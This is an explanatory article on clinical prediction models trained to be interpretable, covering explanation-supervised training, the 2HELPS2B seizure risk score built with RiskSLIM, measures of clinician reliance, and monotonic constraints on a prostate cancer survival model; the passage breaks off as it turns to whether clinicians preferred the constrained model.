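# Clinical models trained to be explainable, and what they change in clinicians' trust, reliance and errors

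## What it means to train for explainability, and how its effect on clinicians is measured

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk or suggest a diagnosis from data such as test results, scans and brain-wave recordings. Many are black boxes, meaning that the formula is either unknown outside the company that made the model or too complicated for anyone to follow. Some researchers use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation of the model after training. Others train the model with an explainability constraint, which is a penalty, rule or restricted form that makes the model give its reasons in a way people can inspect. Both groups hope that clinicians who see the reasons will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

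Suppose an emergency physician has to decide whether a 72-year-old man with pneumonia can go home. She has two models, and both estimate his risk of dying within a month at 12%. One is a points score that its developers limited to five findings, each worth a whole number of points. The man gets two points for his age, two for low blood pressure and two for confusion, and a printed table converts six points into 12%. The other is a neural network that uses 200 entries from his record. A separate program lists age, blood pressure and confusion as the entries that most affected the network's estimate.

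His daughter now mentions that he has been confused for years because he has dementia. With the points score, the physician can take off two points and read the risk for a score of four, which is 6%. With the network, she knows that confusion mattered, but the list comes from an approximation and doesn't give the risk without it. She could delete the entry and run the network again, if the software lets her, though the network may pick up the same confusion from the nursing notes. The points score lets her check and change how confusion is counted, but this doesn't make the score more accurate, and she may be wrong to take the points off. Experiments on clinicians are needed to find out whether they check well.

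### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, until the predictions for past patients come as close as possible to what happened to them. The prediction loss measures the error that remains. To train for explanations as well, researchers add terms to this loss. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) and Shahbazian, Trubitsyna and Mirtaheri (2025), in *Joint explainable and fair AI in healthcare*, give the same general objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

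prediction loss + α × (distance from human explanations) + β × (penalty on the explanation)

The distance term compares two explanations. People supply the "right" one. For example, a radiologist might outline the part of each X-ray that shows the disease. The other comes from an explainer, a function that computes an explanation from the model in its current state. For images, the computed explanation is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most affect the model's output. The distance could then be the average pixel-by-pixel difference between the map and the outline. Training with this term is called explanation supervision. It requires a differentiable explainer, meaning that the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in any model parameter would change the map. Shahbazian and colleagues give Grad-CAM, which builds its heat map from the network's gradients,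 as a typical choice.

The β term needs no human annotation. It penalises explanations that have some undesirable general property, most often a lack of sparsity. In that case, the penalty grows with the number of regions or variables in the explanation.

The weights α and β set how much predictive fit the developers will give up for a better explanation. Suppose version A of a model has a prediction loss of 0.30 and an explanation distance of 0.50, while version B has a loss of 0.33 and a distance of 0.10. When α is zero, A has the lower total, so training favors A. When α is 0.1, the totals are 0.35 for A and 0.34 for B, so training favors B. The switch comes at α = 0.075, where B's 0.03 higher prediction loss equals α times its 0.40 smaller explanation distance.

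Each part of the distance term can cause problems. Producing an explanation at every training step takes a lot of computation. Human outlines may be incomplete, and Shahbazian and colleagues note that where existing knowledge is patchy or inconsistent, penalising every departure from it can introduce bias. The explanation also may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately reflect what determined the output. The distance term rewards a map that resembles the radiologist's outline. If the explainer represents the network poorly, training may bring the map closer to the outline while the prediction still depends on a shortcut, a feature such as a hospital's marker on the film that predicts the label without being medically relevant. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, single out such plausible but unfaithful explanations as a source of misplaced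 confidence, and a model trained to give plausible explanations could be especially prone to them.

### Hard constraints and restricted forms

Training with a penalty can still produce a bad explanation if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. To prevent this, developers can use a hard constraint, a condition that the finished model must satisfy even if doing so raises the loss. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches. From a chosen class of models, it picks the one that minimises the average loss plus C times an interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint. C plays the same role as α and β above. The constraint might be that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure worsens, or that the model uses at most five variables. Shahbazian and colleagues write their constraints on explanations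 as inequalities and train with an augmented Lagrangian, a method that adjusts the weight on each constraint during training.

Rudin and colleagues count the "chosen class of models" in that formula as a constraint in its own right. Developers who search only among points scores, for example, will get a points score. Two other restricted classes matter for medical images. A concept bottleneck predicts named clinical findings, then predicts the outcome from those findings alone. A prototype network classifies a case by its similarity to parts of stored training cases.

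The explanation of a points score is the calculation itself, so it can't misrepresent how the score was reached. Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks have this property only in part, because a clinician can follow the step from findings to diagnosis but not how the neural network gets the findings from the pixels. Rudin and colleagues therefore distinguish fully interpretable models from partially interpretable ones, and often prefer the fully interpretable ones. A network trained with a saliency penalty is less interpretable still, because a clinician can see how it reached its output only through the explainer.

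Requiring a model to be interpretable restricts the models that training can choose from. On the training data, the best model in a smaller class cannot fit better than the best model in a larger class that contains it. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) builds on this view of interpretability as a restriction on learning. It also points out that the restriction can make training harder computationally, because finding a short logical formula that fits the data can be intractable where finding a longer one is not. On new patients, the effect on accuracy has to be measured for each model. A restriction may improve accuracy by keeping a model from fitting noise or shortcuts. There may also be many models that predict about equally well, in which case a search has a good chance of finding an interpretable one among them. Rudin and colleagues say that no scientific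 evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they grant that very small models almost always lose some accuracy.

### Interpretable models or validated ones

The best-known argument for restricted forms comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the black box. If it matched the black box everywhere, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. An explanation model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Even an explanation that matched every prediction could misdescribe how the model works, because two models can reach the same answers from different variables. Rudin's example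 is a model of reoffending that uses age and criminal record. Race is correlated with both, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well, even though the model does not use race.

These points apply to explanations that imitate a model. Rudin's objection to saliency maps is that they show where the important pixels are but not how the network uses them. She prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

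In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) raise similar doubts but recommend that medicine rely instead on rigorous validation, both internal (on held-back patients from the same source) and external (on patients from elsewhere). They argue that current explanation techniques fail in ways that can mislead decisions about individual patients, and they caution against making explainability a condition for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns more narrowly that demanding explanations of today's black boxes in effect means demanding post hoc ones.

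Both camps distrust post hoc explanations, and an interpretable model can be validated like any other. They disagree about whether medicine can do without black-box models. Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or a laboratory value. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally on such data. In one project, on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came when the team could read a model, find errors in the data and correct them. For images she makes a weaker claim, that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. The philosopher Alex London, whose position Mattioli and Pelillo review, would put accuracy first in any case, since medicine has long used treatments that work for reasons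 nobody fully understands.

The camps also differ over what a clinician needs to know. Validation may show that a model is right for 90 patients in 100, but the physician treating the confused man wants to know whether he is one of the other ten. The average can also be misleadingly high. Rudin and colleagues cite a fertility model whose score was inflated because its developers included many obvious cases in the test. Visible reasons could help with the individual patient, but only if the clinician can tell a bad reason from a good one. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models "do not necessarily create or enable trust" and may enable distrust. They say these models let users decide whether to trust them, which is a claim about people that mathematics cannot establish.

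Penalised networks are hard to place in this dispute. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as models that prefer the variables experts consider important when other things are equal. A deep network with a saliency penalty does something similar with pixels, but most of her argument against black boxes still applies to it.

The law does not settle the dispute either, because neither Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act nor the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) conditions for independent review prescribe a method of training. Article 13 obliges developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", can disregard it, and stay aware of automation bias, the human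 tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) quotes the clause on interpretation and criticises it for assuming that explanations help. These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the United States, the FDA's current, non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), says that software that analyses medical images or signals remains a regulated device. Other decision-support software can avoid that status if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The FDA ties this condition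 to automation bias, which it expects to be worse when time is short, and recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Published studies often use one word for both trust and reliance, but Nicolson and colleagues, who studied sonographers estimating the age of a fetus, distinguish them. Trust is an attitude, the clinician's expectation that the model will help when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, with statements such as "I trust the algorithm" rated from 1 to 5. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how much the model's output changes what the clinician decides. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, a doctor may dislike a model and still follow it because the clinic is busy.

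For numerical estimates the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A sonographer first estimates a pregnancy at 200 days. The model estimates 220, and she revises her figure to 213. She has moved 13 of the 20 days between her first estimate and the model's, so the weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65. A value of 0 means that she ignored the model, and 1 means that she adopted its figure. A negative value means that she moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means that she moved past it. When the two estimates start close together, a small revision can produce an extreme value. If the model estimates 220 and she moves from 219 to 217, the weight of advice is −2, though she changed her estimate by only two days. Nicolson and colleagues therefore exclude cases where the clinician's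 first estimate is less than a week from the model's.

A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is good. Clinicians with very different habits can also have the same average weight. An average of 0.65 could come from a clinician who moves 65% of the way towards the model's figure every time, or from one who adopts the figure outright in 65 cases of 100 and ignores it in the other 35, which may be the cases where the model was wrong.

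Appropriate reliance brings in the truth. By the definition of Nicolson and colleagues, a clinician relied on the model if her final estimate is closer to the model's than her first one was, and she had good reason to if the model was closer to the truth than her first estimate. When the two match, her reliance was appropriate. If she moved towards a model that was worse than she was, it was over-reliance; if she failed to move towards a better one, under-reliance. For the sonographer who started at 200 days with advice of 220, the verdict depends on the true age:

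| True age (days) | Error of first estimate | Error of model | If she moves to 213 | If she stays at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 16 | 4 | appropriate | under-reliance |
| 205 | 5 | 15 | over-reliance | appropriate |
| 209 | 9 | 11 | over-reliance | appropriate |

In the last row, the true age is 209 days and the model is slightly worse than the sonographer, so moving towards its estimate counts as over-reliance. Yet her error falls from 9 days to 4, because the truth lay between the two estimates. Nicolson and colleagues state that their definition concerns whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. A study should therefore report errors alongside reliance. When the answer is a yes-or-no diagnosis, there is no distance to measure, so researchers count how often clinicians switch to the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

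Ideally, a clinician's trust in a model is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the model's reliability from case to case. A single questionnaire at the end of a session cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because a dermatologist who rates their trust in a model 4 out of 5 may trust it equally on sharp photographs and on blurred ones where it fails half the time. Researchers have to ask about trust in each case or infer it from what the clinician does.

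### Three stages, and what they leave out

Most of this evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with and without AI support. In a common three-stage design, clinicians judge the cases first unaided, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation. The change between the first two stages estimates the effect of the prediction, and the change between the last two estimates the effect of adding the explanation. Each clinician's judgments are compared with her own from earlier stages, which helps when a study has few participants.

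The fixed order is a weakness because by the last stage clinicians have had more practice at the task and more experience of the model, and may also be tired. Nicolson and colleagues left at least 24 hours between stages, but acknowledge that some participants may have grown more confident only because they were doing the task for the third time. Randomising the order, or giving explanations to only one of two groups, would separate these effects from the effect of the explanations.

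A second limit matters more for models trained to be explainable. If both aided stages use the same constrained model, as in the study by Nicolson and colleagues, the predictions are identical and only the display changes. The comparison can then measure the effect of showing the explanation but not the effect of the training constraint.

To measure that, researchers need a second model, trained on the same data without the constraint, and they need to test both models with explanations visible and hidden. For example, clinicians using the constrained model might err by 12 days on average when they see only predictions and by 10 when they also see explanations, while clinicians using the unconstrained model err by 11 days with or without its post hoc explanations. In that case, the constraint adds one day of error by making the predictions worse, but its explanations reduce error by two days,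 for a net improvement of one day. A three-stage study of the constrained model alone would show the two-day reduction but not the one-day increase. It would also miss the benefit of a constraint that removes a shortcut, which improves the advice even for clinicians who never look at the explanations.

The choice of cases also affects what a study can measure. If a model diagnoses 95 of 100 cases correctly, a clinician who always agrees with it also scores 95, and the researchers have only five cases to test whether an explanation helps clinicians notice the model's mistakes.

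## A seizure-risk score with whole-number points, used in hospitals

2HELPS2B is a points score that estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients who are having an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Many of these patients are unconscious or confused after a stroke, a head injury or an infection. *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* (2020) notes that most seizures after an acute brain injury are subclinical, meaning that only an EEG can detect them. Doctors can look for them by leaving the electrodes on for hours or days, which is called continuous EEG. It is costly and uncomfortable, and where equipment is short it can leave other patients without monitoring, according to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*. Doctors can use 2HELPS2B to decide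 how long to monitor each patient.

The name is a mnemonic for the six findings that earn points:

| Letters | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (cycles per second) | 1 |
| E | Isolated spikes or sharp waves (sporadic epileptiform discharges) | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or separate repeating discharges on each side | 1 |
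| P | "Plus" features: extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| S | A known or suspected earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges that may themselves be seizure activity | 2 |

Suppose a 64-year-old man with sepsis has not woken up after two days. His wife says he had epilepsy in his twenties, which adds one point. In the first hour of EEG, a neurologist sees no repeating patterns but does see a few isolated sharp waves, which add another point. His total of two points corresponds to a seizure risk of 27%.

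*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) introduced the score and its predicted risks. The table below compares those risks with the share of patients who had seizures in that study and in a later study of new patients, *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020).

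| Points | Predicted risk | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 (or more, in 2020) | 88% | 84% | 93% |

### How RiskSLIM chooses the points

The points look like something a committee of neurologists might have agreed on, but a computer chose them from patient records. The method, RiskSLIM (Risk-calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Model), comes from Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. It builds on logistic regression, which gives each finding a weight, adds up the weights of the findings that a patient has, and converts the total into a probability. For 2HELPS2B the conversion works out as

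risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7.

An ordinary logistic regression uses the weights with the lowest average logistic loss. A patient's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model puts a patient's risk at 12% and he has no seizure, the loss is −ln(0.88), or 0.13. If he does have one, it is −ln(0.12), or 2.12. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, and models with a low average loss tend to give risks that match the observed frequencies.

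RiskSLIM minimises

average logistic loss + C₀ × number of findings used

and considers only weights that are whole numbers within a small range. C₀ is a charge for each finding. If it is 0.01, a finding earns its place only by lowering the average loss by more than 0.01. Developers can also make the charge tiny and set a hard limit on the number of findings. Struck and colleagues allowed at most six findings, with weights between −10 and 10. The score also had to agree with medical knowledge about the direction of each effect, so an earlier seizure, for example, could not lower the risk.

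RiskSLIM's forerunner, SLIM, also restricted weights to whole numbers and limited how many variables a score could use. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) explains that SLIM directly minimised the number of wrong yes-or-no classifications. The neurologists needed probabilities because they choose between treatments according to the level of risk, but SLIM's scores don't provide them.

### Why rounding gives a worse score

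Developers commonly build points scores by fitting an ordinary regression and then rounding its weights. Suppose the regression starts from −3 and adds 0.4 for each of three mild findings and 1.6 for a serious one. A patient with only the three mild findings has a total of −1.8, which corresponds to an estimated risk of 14%. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns each 0.4 into 0, so the mild findings no longer count and her estimated risk drops to 5%.

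Developers often multiply the weights before rounding so that the largest becomes 5, which keeps small weights from rounding to zero. In this example, multiplying the whole formula by 5/1.6 changes her total from −1.8 to about −5.6 and her calculated risk to 0.4%, even before rounding. A calculated risk of 86% would rise to 99.6%. The patients stay in the same order of risk, but the percentages are wrong. A third common method is to give every finding one point, which ignores the differences in weight.

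Struck and colleagues compared 2HELPS2B with a conventional regression held to the same limits. The two ranked patients about equally well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.819 for 2HELPS2B and 0.821 for the regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has a seizure than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. But the average gap between predicted and observed risk, called calibration error, was 2.7% for 2HELPS2B and 8.9% for the regression.

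The neurologists asked for a shorter score with at most four findings and several rules about which EEG variables could appear together. RiskSLIM produced one with an AUC of 0.801 and a calibration error of 2.5%, and conventional methods did worse. Ustun and Rudin found that the three rounding methods broke some of the rules. Even with those rules relaxed, their AUCs were between 0.743 and 0.761 and their calibration errors between 7.0% and 24.6%. A more elaborate procedure fitted 1,100 regressions, rounded each one carefully and kept the best result that obeyed every rule. Its calibration error was 2.8%, but its AUC was only 0.745.

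### How the solver proves that its answer is the best

There are about 22 billion ways to pick four of the 87 variables in the seizure data and give each a non-zero whole-number weight between −5 and 5. The solver has to find the best combination without trying them all.

It can do this because the logistic loss is bowl-shaped. At any set of weights, the solver can calculate the loss and its slope, which define a flat surface that touches the bowl at that point and lies on or below it everywhere else. Several of these surfaces, called cutting planes, together approximate the bowl from below. The lowest point of this approximation is easy to find, and no score can have a loss below it.

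The lowest point usually has fractional weights, such as 1.4 points for an earlier seizure. The solver splits the problem into two branches, where an earlier seizure is worth either at most 1 point or at least 2. It finds a lower limit on the loss in each branch and keeps splitting. When it reaches a solution with only whole numbers, it calculates the real loss and adds a new cutting plane there. It discards any branch whose lower limit is no better than the loss of the best score found so far. Older cutting-plane methods had to solve a whole-number problem completely at each step. On an artificial dataset with 20 variables, one of them stalled at its 86th step and still had a poor score after six hours, while Ustun and Rudin's algorithm found a good score in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

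As it runs, the solver tracks the lowest total (loss plus penalties) of any score found so far, and a lower bound on the total of every permitted score. The optimality gap is the difference between these two numbers, divided by the lowest total found. If the lowest total is 0.300 and the bound is 0.297, the gap is 1%, so no permitted score could lower the total by more than 1%. A gap of zero proves that the best score found is optimal. For the four-finding seizure score, the solver reached a gap of zero within 20 minutes.

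The proof covers only the training data and the rules that the developers chose, so the score could still do badly on new patients. But the proof does help developers judge how much their rules reduce performance. RiskSLIM's score had an AUC 0.043 lower than that of an ordinary regression with no limits, which was 0.844. An ordinary regression limited to four findings, with no rounding, had an AUC of 0.742, so a developer who compared only the two regressions could easily overestimate the necessary loss for a four-finding score at about 0.10.

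### Tests on patients

Struck and colleagues trained the score on 5,427 EEG sessions from 4,772 patients, which they say came from three American hospitals. Ustun and Rudin describe the same number of recordings but say they came from 41 hospitals. About one session in eight included a seizure. Struck's team split the data into five parts and tested the score on each part in turn after training on the other four. The AUC averaged 0.819 and ranged from 0.776 to 0.849 across the five parts. Only 38 patients had five points or more, against 3,112 with none, so the table's risk estimates are much less certain for high scores than for low ones.

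The validation study used the records of 2,111 other patients at six centres, five in the United States and one in Brussels. Seizures were more common in this group, at 22.3%. The researchers had decided beforehand that a calibration error below 5% would count as success. The error was 4.0%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8% to 6.2%, so the true error could be above that limit. The AUC was 0.804. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the validation team was not independent.

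In both studies, 34% of patients with two points had seizures, compared with the 27% the score predicts. The whole-number restriction may be part of the reason. RiskSLIM uses one formula for every total, with a fixed step between totals, so it can't raise the predicted risk for two points without also changing the predictions for other totals.

### What simplicity cost

Rudin's claim, as the previous section described, is that simple models do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables. The seizure data allow a direct check, because both papers also fitted a logistic regression without the restrictions:

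| Model | Findings used | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7% |
| Unrestricted regression, 2017 study | 21 | 0.837 | 2.0% |
| Four-finding score | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5% |
| Unrestricted regression, Ustun and Rudin | 29 | 0.844 | 2.6% |

2HELPS2B is somewhat less accurate than the 21-variable model. Among 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one who will have a seizure and one who won't, the 21-variable model puts about 18 more pairs in the right order. The two models' confidence intervals overlap, and a neurologist at the bedside could hardly work out 21 fractional weights by hand, so the developers had good reason to accept the loss. The four-finding score lost more than twice as much accuracy. A five-finding version recovered some of that loss, with an AUC of 0.816, but the neurologists preferred four findings because the fifth took longer to check.

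These comparisons test the claim only in part, because the unrestricted models are also logistic regressions, which add up findings just as 2HELPS2B does. Neither paper compares 2HELPS2B with a neural network or a large set of decision trees, which could pick up combinations, such as two patterns that are dangerous only together. The results support the view that a few whole-number weights can do nearly as well as many fractional ones, but they don't show how much accuracy a black box might add.

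The claim also depends on having good variables. In Ustun and Rudin's tests on six public datasets, RiskSLIM had its worst calibration error, 11.7%, on a collection of e-mails described by word frequencies, which are continuous measurements. After 20 minutes the solver still had an optimality gap of 27.8%, so a clearly better five-variable score may exist. On a dataset of 961 mammograms, RiskSLIM proved its score optimal and reached an AUC of 0.843, but the score used descriptions such as "irregular shape", not the images themselves.

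2HELPS2B has the same limit. Its inputs are patterns that trained readers have already recognised in the EEG, and the people who entered data for the first study had to pass an examination on the terminology. An hour of EEG sampled on 16 channels 200 times a second contains about 11.5 million voltage readings, and a doctor could learn nothing about seizures from any five or six of them. The same is true of single pixels in an X-ray. A person or a program has to find the patterns before a points score can add them up. Researchers have trained a separate kind of constrained model, a prototype network, to recognise the EEG patterns.

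### Monitoring time and missed seizures

In the validation study, researchers also used the score to recommend how long to monitor patients. They calculated it from the first hour of EEG, left out patients who had already had a seizure by then, and estimated how long the others needed monitoring. They counted a seizure as missed if it would have happened after the recommended monitoring ended but within 72 hours.

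| Points in first hour | Patients | Had a seizure | Recommended monitoring | Had a seizure that the recommendation would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 597 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 310 | 26.6% | at least 24 hours | 3.1% |

The miss rates look low partly because they are shares of all patients, most of whom never have a seizure. If we multiply each group's rate by its size, the recommendations would miss seizures in about 52 of the roughly 173 patients who had one after the first hour, or 30%. This rough figure is probably too high, because the researchers also advise longer monitoring for anyone whose score rises to two during the first 12 hours. It also compares the recommendations with 72 hours of monitoring for everyone, which few hospitals could afford. Doctors would have to monitor the three groups for 3.3, 29 and 30.3 hours to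 bring the miss rate in each below 2%. Neurologists have no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. In an editorial on the original study, which Remaly summarises, Czeisler and Claassen wrote that low-risk patients might not need long monitoring but that it remained unclear how much risk was acceptable.

*Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a Duke University news article by Kingery, gives the developers' figures from actual use. After a year at the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6%, and the two hospitals had saved $6.1 million. Four more hospitals had started to use the score, and the developers calculated that nationwide use would save $54 million a year. Kingery adds that the hospitals could monitor nearly three times as many patients, but this restates the fall in monitoring time, because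 if each patient needs 36.4% as much time, the same total time covers 2.7 times as many patients.

Kingery describes no comparison group and gives no count of missed seizures. Monitoring times could have fallen for other reasons, such as a general effort to save money, and the article offers no way to separate these from the effect of the score. It offers even less evidence for the claim in its title. One of the developers, the neurologist Brandon Westover, says the score is saving lives because it lets hospitals find seizures in people who would otherwise go unmonitored. That is plausible, but finding more seizures doesn't necessarily prevent deaths. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to continuous EEG for 30 to 48 hours or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more abnormal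 activity, but after six months about the same number of patients had died in each group. The trial is somewhat reassuring about shorter monitoring, though it didn't test 2HELPS2B and was small enough to miss a modest difference in deaths.

In 2020 Struck and colleagues listed cost-effectiveness in practice, seizure detection across a whole hospital or ward, and patients' outcomes as questions for future research. Other researchers have since studied new uses for the score. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* applies it to ordinary short recordings, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether it is related to recovery after sedation and to death in hospital. Both papers are about what the score can predict, not how doctors respond to it.

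### Whether doctors overrule it

Neither the 2017 study nor the 2020 study measured doctors' trust in the score or how often they departed from it, and Kingery gives no such figures either. MDCalc's *2HELPS2B Score*, a public online calculator, warns that the tool does not replace clinical judgment, so its users are free to overrule it. With one rival score, seizures were more common among patients with 3.5 points than among those with 4. Ustun and Rudin report that their medical collaborators thought such reversals could make doctors doubt the predictions.

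The fall in monitoring time suggests that doctors at the two hospitals acted on the score. It doesn't show whether they relied on it appropriately, because monitoring would also fall if they stopped at one hour for every patient with no points, including the 3% who later had a seizure. Those mistakes are hard to detect because nobody records subclinical seizures once the electrodes are off. To find out whether doctors overrule the score in the right cases, a hospital would have to keep monitoring some patients after the doctor would have stopped, then compare the doctor's decision and the score's recommendation with the later EEG.

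## A prostate cancer model made to agree with clinicians' experience

The developers of 2HELPS2B required every finding to affect the risk in the medically expected direction. Developers can apply the same rule, called a monotonic constraint, to a model that is far too large to read. Under this constraint, when one input rises and the others stay the same, the prediction may move in only one direction or stay level.

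Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, put such constraints on a model that predicts survival after prostate cancer treatment. They then asked clinicians to choose between the constrained model and an unconstrained one, which few researchers have done. Their data came from 85,432 American men diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 who had their prostate removed or received radiotherapy. The model uses 23 features to predict whether a man will be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of these men were. The team built it with XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees.

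Doctors expect survival to fall, or at least not to rise, as tumour stage increases and everything else stays the same. Neither the unconstrained XGBoost model nor a neural network trained on the same data followed this pattern, and their curves for the effect of stage were very different.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

Vallon and colleagues suspect that underspecification is part of the reason. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that predict equally well on patients left out of training but behave differently in other ways.

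For example, suppose stage and grade (how abnormal the cancer cells look) both run from 1 to 4, and every patient in the data has the same number for both. One model calculates risk as stage + grade, and another as 3 × grade − stage. The two models agree on every patient in the data, so testing their accuracy on these patients can't distinguish them. For a man with stage 2 and grade 2, both give 4. But if his stage rises to 3 while his grade stays at 2, the first model raises his risk to 5 and the second lowers it to 3.

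In real data, stage, grade and blood tests tend to worsen together, so few patients differ in only one of them. Rare combinations can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model trained on data from 68,345 men showed unexpected rises in predicted survival at common values of a feature as well as at rare ones. The team names noise and selection bias as other possible causes and doesn't claim to know how much each contributed.

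### From a survey to a constraint

The team surveyed clinicians about their expectations and received five responses. For each feature, the clinicians judged how an increase would affect a patient's chance of survival if the other features stayed fixed. The team kept the features for which a majority expected an increase to always raise or always lower the chance of survival, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator.

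For each of the nine remaining features, a higher value must not raise predicted survival. The features are age, other illnesses, four measures of stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a protein measured in the blood), and two Gleason patterns, which are grades for the two most common types of cancer tissue in the sample. The team based these constraints on a survey of very few people's opinions. It could have used published research, but decided that a survey would be quicker and would capture knowledge that nobody had written down.

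A small example shows what a constraint does in training. Here are 200 imaginary men, with the predictions of a single decision tree:

| Stage | Men | Alive after ten years | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100 | 82 | 82% | 82% |
| T2 | 60 | 42 | 70% | 72% |
| T3 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 72% |

The tree first separates T1 from the later stages and predicts 82% for T1 and 72% for the rest. The constraint allows this split. The next split would separate T2 from T3 and predict 70% for T2 and 75% for T3. The constraint forbids it because men with the higher stage would get the better prediction, so both groups stay at 72%. With so few patients, the five-point difference has a standard error of about nine points and may well be due to chance.

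Splits on other features could also break the rule. If the tree divides the T2 and T3 men by age and 84% of the younger ones survived, a younger man with T2 would get a better prediction than a man of the same age with T1, whose prediction is still 82%. XGBoost prevents this by setting a limit halfway between the two sides of the first split, here 77%. Later splits can't move predictions for the T1 men below that limit or predictions for the others above it, so the younger men with T2 or T3 get 77%. XGBoost does these calculations in log odds, but the logic is the same. It applies the rule in every tree, so the sum of the trees' predictions can't rise with stage either.

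### What the constraints changed

The team checked the models with partial dependence plots. To draw one for stage, they set every test patient to the lowest stage and averaged the predictions, then repeated this for each higher stage. In the unconstrained model trained on 68,345 men, predicted survival rose and fell irregularly as tumour stage, PSA or the second Gleason pattern increased, whereas in the constrained model it only fell or stayed level. Both models had an AUC of 0.77.

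The plots show averages, so predicted survival could fall on the plot while the model predicts a rise for some patients. XGBoost's constraint is stricter because it holds for every patient. *Decision trees* distinguishes between imposing a constraint during training and verifying afterwards that a model obeys it. A developer who relies on verification needs to test the model's predictions for individual patients.

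Vallon and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on random samples of 100 to 8,000 men, with 300 samples at each of 18 sizes. The constrained model was more accurate with 100 or 200 men, where clinicians' knowledge could make up for the lack of data. With larger samples the two were about equally accurate. The difference between their predictions shrank as the samples grew, but levelled off above zero.

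The team then forced all nine features in the wrong direction. Accuracy was significantly worse at every sample size, so the data support the clinicians' expectations as a group. But this test can't show that each expectation is right, because one mistaken constraint could go unnoticed among eight correct ones.

### Whether clinicians preferred the constrained model

Chatbot developers train their models partly on people's choices between two answers. Vallon's team wanted to know whether clinicians' choices could improve risk models in the same way. That would work only if clinicians could recognise the better model from its predictions for individual patients.

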